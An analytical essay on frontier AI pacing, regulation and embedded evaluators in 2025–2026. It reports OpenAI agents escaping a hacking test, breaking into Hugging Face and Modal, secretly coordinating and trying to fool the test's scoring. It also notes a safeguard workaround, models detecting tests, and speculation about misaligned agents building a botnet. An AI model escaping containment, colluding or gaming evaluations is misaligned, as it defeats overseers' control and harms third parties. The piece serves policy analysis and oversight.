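### Did the companies use China to win lighter rules?

In August 2025 the legal scholar Gilad Abiri published *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a critique of the "Regulation Sacrifice", Abiri's term for the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri (2025) thinks this belief survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. If two countries each drop their safeguards for fear that the other will get ahead, both are exposed to the accidents and misuse that the safeguards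 were meant to prevent.

Abiri argues that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if a lead in AI lasts, regulation slows companies down substantially, and the extra speed improves national security by more than the lost oversight harms it. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, clear rules can encourage investment by reducing uncertainty, and weaker oversight makes it easier for adversaries to obtain dangerous capabilities.

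OpenAI's submission supports much of the charge. In it, Lehane warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and gave this as a reason to protect the company from state safety laws. Google's submission was similar but less dramatic. The company described a "global AI competition", complained that policymakers had paid disproportionate attention to AI's risks, and asked for federal preemption of state laws.

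Anthropic's submission is a poor example of a developer using competition with China to argue for deregulation. Abiri quotes the company as urging the government to "identify and eliminate regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment". The original sentence continues "at the federal agencies" and appears in a section about helping the government buy and use AI. It was not a request to deregulate Anthropic. Abiri joins it to a warning about American technological leadership from a separate section on electricity. Anthropic did want faster permits for power plants and data centres, which is a form of deregulation. But it used competition with China mainly to argue for more government control, including tighter chip rules and a federal capacity to test models, which might later justify compulsory tests.

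The companies also may not have gained much from these submissions, because Trump had rescinded Biden's order and made dominance the official goal before any of them arrived. Lehane stated that goal in the president's words at the top of OpenAI's letter. The companies may well have encouraged the policy, as Abiri says, but in March 2025 they were partly repeating what the White House had already decided.

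Abiri's first assumption matters most for the later campaign to slow down. Both sides accept that the American lead was small. Lehane wrote that it was "not wide and is narrowing", and Altman told Cruz that it was "not a huge amount of time". Abiri concludes that so short a lead is not worth the loss of safeguards, while OpenAI concluded that America had to hurry. Abiri has the better argument if rivals can copy each advance within months. But if recursive self-improvement makes small leads grow, giving up a few months would do more harm to America's position than the benchmark gap suggests.

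### A lead now and an agreement later

A company can want its country to lead and still favour coordination later. If export controls keep a foreign lab from catching up, the lab's government has less to gain from racing and may be more willing to accept a deal. A lead also gives the leading country some time to be cautious.

The 2025 submissions offer only limited support for this reading. Lehane explained how a country could move from OpenAI's second tier to the first, but described no way for China to leave the third. Anthropic ended by hoping that America "remains dominant over China and our other adversaries". Neither company said how large a lead would be enough, or what should happen once the United States had it. This omission is weak evidence, since the White House had asked how to stay ahead and lobbyists who want to be heard usually answer the question they are asked. Some of the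 requests could have helped with a later agreement. For example, OpenAI wanted to develop security features built into chips to keep the chips from being diverted to China. Similar features might let inspectors check how a lab was using its computing power, although OpenAI did not propose them for that purpose.

The Chinese government cannot easily tell whether the United States wants a lead in AI as a bargaining tool or as a permanent advantage, and if it believes the latter, it has a strong reason to race. As early as July 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony" and obstructing other countries' development, Abiri reports.

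### Amodei and Hassabis in January 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) argued for limited rules at home and patience about stronger ones. He thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", even though politicians had become more interested in AI's opportunities than its risks. He partly blamed that shift on people who had provoked a backlash by calling for extreme measures in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify them.

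Amodei wanted companies to take voluntary steps and governments to pass simple laws that imposed as little burden as possible. He was wary of going further because regulation can destroy economic value, often backfires, and coerces people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right. He saw a decent chance that much stronger action would eventually be necessary. Such action would require better evidence of imminent, concrete danger, and enough understanding of that danger to write a rule that might reduce it.

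This left governments little time, because Amodei wrote in the same essay that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away. A legislature that waited for clear evidence before drafting a law could easily take that long. Amodei dismissed stopping or substantially slowing AI as unworkable, since other companies and authoritarian countries would continue. But he thought a modest slowdown was possible if democracies denied their rivals chips, then used part of the resulting lead to build AI more carefully under common rules for their own companies.

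Amodei and Hassabis discussed the same problem that month at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Hassabis said that a somewhat slower pace would help society get the transition right, but would take coordination. Asked in an interview whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too, he said he thought so. That condition required China's agreement. Amodei also wished for more time, but he said geopolitical rivals were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He hoped to make China's agreement unnecessary. If America stopped selling chips to China, he suggested, the race would be mainly between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work it out.

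## The employees' letter of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of competing AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of pacing frontier AI. In March 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had sent the White House their plans for keeping America ahead, and none of the plans proposed limiting how fast AI is developed. Much of what changed their employees' minds happened in June and July 2026.

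### Anthropic's two proposals in June

According to Axios, Anthropic's June 4 statement on recursive self-improvement made it the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and that its research institute would help build the systems this required. It saw little use in pausing alone, which would mostly change who was in the lead. It cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify each other's restraint, but warned that such arrangements had taken decades to build and that there would not be that much time for AI. Fortune (2026) described the statement as a call for "an industrywide pause", although Anthropic had asked only for the ability to pause. Fortune also reported that the statement came as the company, valued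 at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same month, Amodei wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and called for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. In January he had wanted simple laws that imposed as little burden as possible. Under the new proposal, models above a threshold of computing power would be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Either an agency or private testers under government inspection could run the tests, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

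This plan would control what companies release but not how fast they build, so a lab whose model passed could start on a much stronger one the next day. The international part also differed from the June 4 statement, in which labs in several countries would check on one another. Amodei wanted democracies to form a coalition that shared chips among its members, denied them to adversaries and admitted other countries as they accepted its standards. He allowed for tougher measures, perhaps soon, if AI came to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft.

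### Washington restricts new models

The Trump administration was already moving towards a bigger role. Fortune (2026) reported that an executive order of June 2 directed agencies to design a process for vetting models before release. On June 12, before that process existed, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) explained that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's non-citizen staff, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

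Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which were meant to keep users from accessing the hacking abilities of the underlying Mythos model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and would probably also work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such ban. It still wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Some observers suspected a grudge, since in February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a contract dispute with the Pentagon. Others thought Anthropic had invited the ban by advertising how dangerous its models were.

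The department lifted the controls on June 30, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). By then the administration had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to customers the government approved. Altman told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Those limits ended in early July. A White House official then denied giving OpenAI clearance, saying the company had never needed it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

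These restrictions slowed sales but did not limit training. They also showed that the government could take a leading model off the market in an evening without a new law. The government had no published standard for doing so, and for two weeks it treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI. A lab that expects such treatment has good reason to want rules that apply to its rivals at the same time.

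### OpenAI's agents break out of a test

On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. The models, running with reduced safeguards, found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, before anyone at OpenAI had connected it to the test. The models had also broken into an application on Modal, a cloud computing service.

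Altman said the Hugging Face breach was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, Axios reported. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called it a "warning shot" and acknowledged that in late May one of the company's teams had seen agents getting unauthorised internet access. Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

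OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, investigate on its premises for six days. Their August 26 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had learned to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had first said that the models were trying to get the test's answers. The investigators concluded that the models were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool it.

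The inquiry also shows the limits of access by invitation. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could cover, excluded its own response to the incident, and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment, though it accepted roughly $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues stood by their conclusions and said they had noted any important redactions. They also admitted that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting future investigators had affected their judgement calls about drafting and redaction. An evaluator with a legal right to access would have less reason to worry about this.

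### What the letter asked for

The signatories had only OpenAI's first account of the incident when they signed the letter a week after the company's disclosure, and the letter does not mention the incident. *Pacing the Frontier* consists of two short paragraphs and a request. In the first paragraph, the signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. In the second, they say that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They then ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

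"Support" could mean money, diplomacy or little more than a friendly statement. The letter does not specify an agency, a budget, a deadline or which countries should take part. It also does not say how dangerous AI would have to become before anyone used the tools, or who would decide. A government could grant the request by funding research without ever slowing AI development.

CNN, like Axios, overstated the request. Its story, carried by ABC7 as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), said that the signatories had urged Washington to slow the pace of AI. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from somebody outside the companies.

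### What the tools could be

A week later, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described much more concretely what such tools might do. It set out four kinds of rule that the US government could impose on American companies.

| Rule | What somebody would have to check | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause: all computing power goes to serving customers | That none goes to training | Staff could still prepare data and improve efficiency for later |
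| Quotas: for example, at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | How each company divides its computing power | Much of the delay comes early, when AI is less dangerous |
| Older models only: AI may help with AI research only if its training ended at least nine months ago | Whether a model's work counts as AI research | The boundary of AI research is hard to draw |
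| Risk ceiling: for example, less than a 1% existential risk per company per month | Outside assessors' estimates of the risk | Companies can put pressure on the assessors |

The quotas would leave 5% of a company's computing power for making its models more capable. A company might cheat by labelling ordinary research as safety work, and a regulator would struggle to tell the difference. The project would therefore make companies publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that did capabilities research under that label would then pay for it all and share the benefit with its competitors. The project would start this quota at about 5% and raise it once the publication rules worked.

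The project considers the risk ceiling the best of the four if done well, because it rewards companies for making AI safer as well as for going slowly. But 1% a month is a very high risk. Three companies that each operated at that level for a year and a half would together have about a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe. For comparison, the project notes that the FAA allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The project estimates, for illustration, that going at full speed would carry a 75% chance of AI permanently taking control, and that this rule could reduce it to around 40% while America stayed ahead of China.

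All of this depends on inspection. The project would give auditors employee-level access, so they could check where computing power went and test unreleased models. According to the project, this would be enough within the United States if the government punished violations. A foreign government could tamper with its own data centres, so an international agreement would need stronger equipment, such as devices that monitor traffic between chips. It would also need a way to find undeclared data centres.

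The letter had asked for an international effort, and the project's earlier plan, *AI 2040*, had put international coordination before serious domestic rules. The August proposal reversed the order, partly because the US government can regulate American companies without China's consent and could use the experience in a later agreement. The project also argued that slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones, which learn from American models and could steal American research. It estimated the American lead at four to eight months, but thought China would take about a year to catch up if American progress stopped.

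The case for starting with domestic rules depends heavily on that estimate, which is uncertain. In the same month as the letter, a Chinese company released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that reached frontier-level performance, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. If Chinese labs depend less on American work than the project believes, the lead would shrink faster under domestic rules. Even by its own figures, the project expected American rules to gain about a year at most, compared with years or possibly decades from an international agreement, and it wanted to move to such an agreement as early as possible.

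Some forecasters thought beginning aggressive pacing at once was clearly good and others thought it roughly neutral, but all favoured trying a moderate version immediately. They also considered how a government might abuse each rule. A quota on computing power applies to every company equally, but a risk assessment depends on judgement, which an administration could skew against a company it disliked. After the events of June, Anthropic might well prefer the quota for that reason.

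### Who signed

A July 28 copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Nearly half came from Anthropic. The shares of staff in the table come from a slightly later count that evening, which divided each company's signatures by its number of employees on LinkedIn. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the count.

| Company | Signatures on July 28 | Share of staff | Some senior signatories |
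|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | Dario Amodei, chief executive; co-founders Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% | Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer; Anca Dragan, a vice president for AI safety |
| Meta | 62 | No figure | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI |

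The percentages are rough, particularly for Google, where some signatories worked outside the AI laboratory. Even so, the great majority of employees did not sign on the first day, although some may never have seen the letter. Most of the job titles on the list are technical, but recruiters and sales staff also signed.

A July 29 copy of the letter's website listed 1,171 names. Zvi counted 1,224 the same day, and the programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 on August 2. The signatories included DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Ilya Sutskever, who had helped write OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international agency and now ran his own company, Safe Superintelligence.

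The prominent names at the top of the list did not include Altman, Hassabis, Musk or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Zvi thought xAI was the one frontier company conspicuously missing. Dean Ball's signature as OpenAI's head of strategic futures was more surprising, because Ball had written in 2025 that there was no path to global oversight of AI. Ball now thought that having no plan for slowing down would be negligent and that an agreement could begin with just the United States and China.

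### The companies behind the letter

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. Altman told reporters at the Capitol on July 29 that OpenAI had helped with the wording. According to Axios, he was referring to the company's researchers.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter on the day it appeared, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Anthropic said it supported the petition and pointed to its own June research. OpenAI said that progress might "at some point in the future" become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. On July 29, ABC7 reported that Meta had declined to comment and Google had not yet responded. On July 28, Zuckerberg had complained that rival labs' discourse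 was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", and his chief scientist had signed the letter the same day.

Altman took the request to the government in person. He had talked with the White House about building tools for pacing, Axios reported, and he wanted the government to control both the tools and the decision to use them. But he was mainly there to preview Astra, OpenAI's next and most powerful family of models. Such a preview is relevant to pacing because it shows officials both why they might need to slow AI development and what America would give up by doing so.

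Officials heard several other proposals that month. On July 14, Hassabis had suggested a standards body, funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, that would test models before release and might later enforce binding rules. Amodei repeated his call for mandatory testing on July 27, while Huang and others campaigned for open-weight models. In Congress, Representative Ted Lieu linked the employees' letter to a proposed bill for an AI "kill switch". The administration had argued that international AI governance would hold America back in competition with China. At the end of July it was close to issuing a voluntary process for reviewing new models, which would cover their release but leave the pace of development to the companies.

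### What an employees' letter can do

A warning about AI from staff at four rivals is harder to dismiss as marketing or an attempt to hamper competitors than a warning from a single company, because a rule that helped one of their employers might well hurt another. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that so much agreement across bitter rivalries was itself a warning.

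The signatures from Google and Meta are the most informative to an official. Anthropic had already published its view and its chief executive signed, so another 500 names from its employees add little. Google and Meta had not endorsed the letter, yet 253 of their employees signed it on the first day, including senior scientists. The letter showed that Meta's chief scientist wanted tools for pacing AI while its chief executive was attacking the labs that warned about it, something no statement from Meta would have revealed.

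John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had become chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that the industry might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. In the race between two labs, at some levels of fine, each lab would go slowly only if it thought its rival probably would too. A public letter can make each lab a little more confident of that, but it cannot raise the fine or the chance of catching a cheat. The signatories commented in a personal capacity, so their names did not commit their employers.

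Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected more bluntly: "It is their company. They could just stop." This objection applies more strongly to Amodei than to a research engineer at Google, who could resign but could not halt a training run. Anthropic's reply, as in June, was that stopping alone would give somebody else the lead. That is a fair answer on a full pause, but it does not excuse a lab from taking smaller steps. OpenAI had just delayed some of its training to deal with a security failure, without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

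Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, criticized the letter for "softpedaling". In a critique that Zvi quoted at length, he argued that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean that summer's hacking incidents or the end of humanity, and that readers would probably assume the first while many signatories meant the second. He doubted that security measures or oversight, though they sound reassuring, would restrain a self-improving superintelligence. He argued that a bridge some engineers expected to collapse would be closed, and that nobody would introduce the problem by saying how much the bridge could improve commutes.

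Zvi agreed that the letter understated the danger but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and worthwhile, because stronger wording would have lost signatures. The signatories' comments support this. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague, Vie McCoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Both could sign a request for tools, but they probably would not have accepted the same trigger or speed limit.

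The extinction statement that the lab leaders signed in 2023 named no policy. *Pacing the Frontier* went somewhat further by asking a particular government to do a particular kind of work. But Soares was right about the drawback of vague wording. The letter had so few terms that nobody could later show that a company had broken them or that the government had refused them. Schulman had hoped that labs would begin designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved, and in September Amodei published a more specific plan.

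## Anthropic's three-step plan of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the whole industry to start slowing down. The employees' letter in July had asked only for tools that might make a slowdown possible. Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The other two were requests to everybody else, as Vonk (2026) pointed out the same day in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*.

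### A resignation in the same week

A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that both companies were behaving irresponsibly and "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence that could improve itself. Several Anthropic employees backed him publicly, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). One was Evan Hubinger, a safety lead, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%.

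Anthropic had started on something like the first step a month before the essay. METR staff had been working there since August 12, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The timing still made the essay look like a reply to Coxon, and his resignation may have hastened it.

### Why slow down now and not in 2023

Amodei wrote that two things had changed his mind. The first was his view that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement.

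His second reason was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to. The damage was small, but Amodei thought this was only because the agents were not very capable. He thought a group that was equally misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) but better at hacking could do catastrophic harm. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Since Anthropic and others had had similar but milder incidents, he wanted every frontier company to act as if this one had happened to it.

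The forecast of 6 to 12 months expresses a concern and is not based on a calculation. It assumes that the agents' hacking ability will grow faster than the defences of the computers they attack, although defenders can use the same models. If the forecast is right, the danger would arrive between March and September 2027, leaving very little time for the second and third steps of the plan.

Amodei also explained why he had not wanted to slow down earlier. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought they had no good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling models that could. He compared the attempt to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight"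 into how AI goes wrong. He believed that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

This is a good argument about laboratory research, but a slowdown has other purposes too. Amodei added that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that more time for public debate is surely a good thing. That was just as true in 2023, when countries also needed to work out how to check on one another, a job that Anthropic's June essay said had taken decades for nuclear weapons. A slower pace in 2023 might have left governments better prepared, even if it had taught researchers little about alignment.

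The essay also departs from what Amodei wrote in January, when he dismissed substantially slowing AI as unworkable because other companies and authoritarian states would keep developing it. He still saw that obstacle, but now thought a coordinated plan could give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This is possible only if the other companies, and eventually China, slow down too.

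### What each step requires

Amodei defines pacing as companies taking enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. The yearly cap that OpenAI suggested in 2023 would instead have applied to careful and careless labs alike. Under Amodei's definition, a lab that did its safety work quickly could keep moving quickly, so the choice of evaluators matters a great deal.

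| Step | Who must act | How anyone could check | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each frontier company | Evaluators see internal work and publish findings | The company sets the terms and can end them |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies, with government support | Evaluators inside every company that takes part | One company stays out, or the law forbids the deal |
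| Global coordination | The United States and other democracies, then authoritarian governments | Inspection in countries that do not trust each other | A government hides its training runs |

The evaluators in the first step verify that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its finished models are aligned and whether its training processes produce aligned AI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this assessment requires evaluators inside the company. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before release. The Hugging Face incident happened much earlier in development, so such a test could not have caught it. A misaligned model might do its worst damage while only the company's staff are using it, for example by tampering with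 the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's own monitoring, which nobody can judge by testing the model alone. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its example of the Hugging Face incident is hard to rebut.

Amodei calls this step the key to verifying any later promise about pace. In the race between two labs, an evaluator who could see training runs would raise the chance of catching a lab that cheats. Rivals would also not have to show each other their records, because each would need to trust only the evaluator's verdict. But the arrangement covers only the companies that accept it. METR's staff at Anthropic cannot tell OpenAI whether Google is keeping an agreement, or report on what a lab in Beijing is doing.

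For the second step, Amodei wanted the leading companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. That support would not be easy to get. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed pushback from President Trump among the obstacles, along with competition and the profit motive. A single well-funded company that stayed out could also undo the agreement, as the example of the foreign lab showed. In November, Amodei restated this step as governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI, which gives governments a larger role than the original wording did.

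For the third step, according to ABC News, Amodei thought the most feasible agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons or helping users to make them. He thought it would be harder to get the United States and its adversaries to test models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body, and hardest to agree on a "speed limit" for recursive self-improvement. Amodei argued that each country would give up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and that doing so might make everyone much safer. He compared the limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

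The easiest of these to sign may be harder to check than the others, since negotiators had failed to agree on how to verify limits on biological weapons, as Ho and colleagues noted in 2023. The comparison with missiles is also weak. A country that accepts a cap on missiles can still deter an attack as long as enough of them would survive one. A limit on the speed of AI development leaves a country with no similar protection. If recursive self-improvement makes small leads grow, a country that secretly kept going "extremely fast" could soon be far ahead of one that obeyed. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, described Anthropic's earlier call for a multi-country slowdown as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

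Amodei wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in order. A ban on AI-made biological weapons, for instance, could start before American companies had reached any agreement among themselves.

### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei's precedent for the first step is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. These supervisors see how the bank works from day to day, so they do not have to rely on the reports it chooses to send. Embedded evaluators would have the same advantage over testers who are given a finished model and a limited time to test it.

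Bank supervisors have authority that an evaluator at Anthropic lacks. A bank cannot make them leave, and they can go beyond publishing an opinion by issuing formal criticism and escalating it if the bank does not respond. Their power still depends on policy. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wanted regulators to scrap recent rules that made such criticism harder to issue.

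Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR, and METR is not independent enough. METR discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw under the legal standards for accountants, and even suspected an attempt to evade oversight.

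That suspicion is hard to reconcile with what METR published seven weeks later, which included several things Anthropic would probably have preferred to leave out. The points about staffing and authority are more convincing.

### METR inside Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting company Accenture, and in early discussions with Hugging Face. It wrote that evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how a test can mislead, and independence, so they should hold no equity in the company they assess.

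According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Bot Mutiny reported that METR's main assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. That is around 140 working days, compared with 18 for the three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI in the summer. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The team was still small for a company with more than 5,000 employees, going by July's count of signatures.

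METR's access let it read the private version of a report that Anthropic had published in August. The public version said that AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public version was not false, but an official who read only that version would have come away with a more reassuring picture.

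METR, which had access to private data, also disagreed with Anthropic on a more important point. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Any pacing rule that tightens when a model reaches a threshold will produce disputes like this one.

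METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. This supports Amodei's first reason for slowing down, although METR dated the change from late 2025, when causes other than AI probably contributed, and Amodei had dated it from the summer of 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Scripps News contrasted Anthropic's acceleration with its chief executive's call for an industry slowdown in the headline *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

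The estimate is too rough to enforce a speed limit on AI progress. It rests on an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In METR's preferred analysis, the score was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. If a law had capped progress at 1.5 times the old rate, Anthropic would have broken it by the 1.9 figure but complied by the 1.4 figure. This uncertainty remained even after METR had spent eleven weeks inside the company. OpenAI's 2023 proposal had no unit for measuring a lab's speed. The index provides one, but its margin of error is wide, so a workable limit would probably have to apply to something easier to measure, such as computing power or waiting time.

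### What Anthropic kept back

Nolan reported that Amodei had promised in September to let evaluators publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The actual terms were more restrictive. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what information falls into those categories. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a broader right to redact any non-public information in the report.

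Anthropic redacted METR's November report heavily. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reported almost no redactions that mattered to its conclusions. That report was about whether AI agents could operate inside the companies without permission, while the November report was about how fast research was going and why, which is much closer to a trade secret.

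The redactions are awkward for the plan. Anthropic made them because publishing the details might speed up everyone else, which is a reasonable concern for a company that wants a slower race. But the evidence that best shows how fast a lab is moving would also help its rivals most, so if evaluators verify a pacing agreement, the other companies will have to accept their verdict largely on trust. Bank supervisors also keep most of what they see confidential, but they answer to a government, whereas METR was working under terms that Anthropic had set.

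Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a conference in October that nobody can compare evaluators' results if different companies use inconsistent methods, and that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Comparable results are important to the second step because each company would want to know that its rivals faced the same standard.

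### What Altman, Hassabis and Musk endorsed

The other chief executives welcomed the essay within days. Altman went furthest. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow suit, according to ABC News. He also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that Altman had told employees the company was considering slowing down, and that OpenAI had delayed the launch of Astra the week before to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI also put off going public that year while it continued its safety work. Both delays were sacrifices, but neither limited how fast the company could train its next model.

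Musk posted "Dario is right" and repeated his view that artificial general intelligence is a greater danger to humanity than nuclear weapons. According to Gibson, Musk agreed that AI was dangerous but made no promise on behalf of xAI. Axios reported that Hassabis also backed the call. The standards body he proposed in July overlaps with the plan's second step, since it could eventually enforce common rules on American companies. But it would test models before release, and Apollo thinks that is too late for outsiders to get involved.

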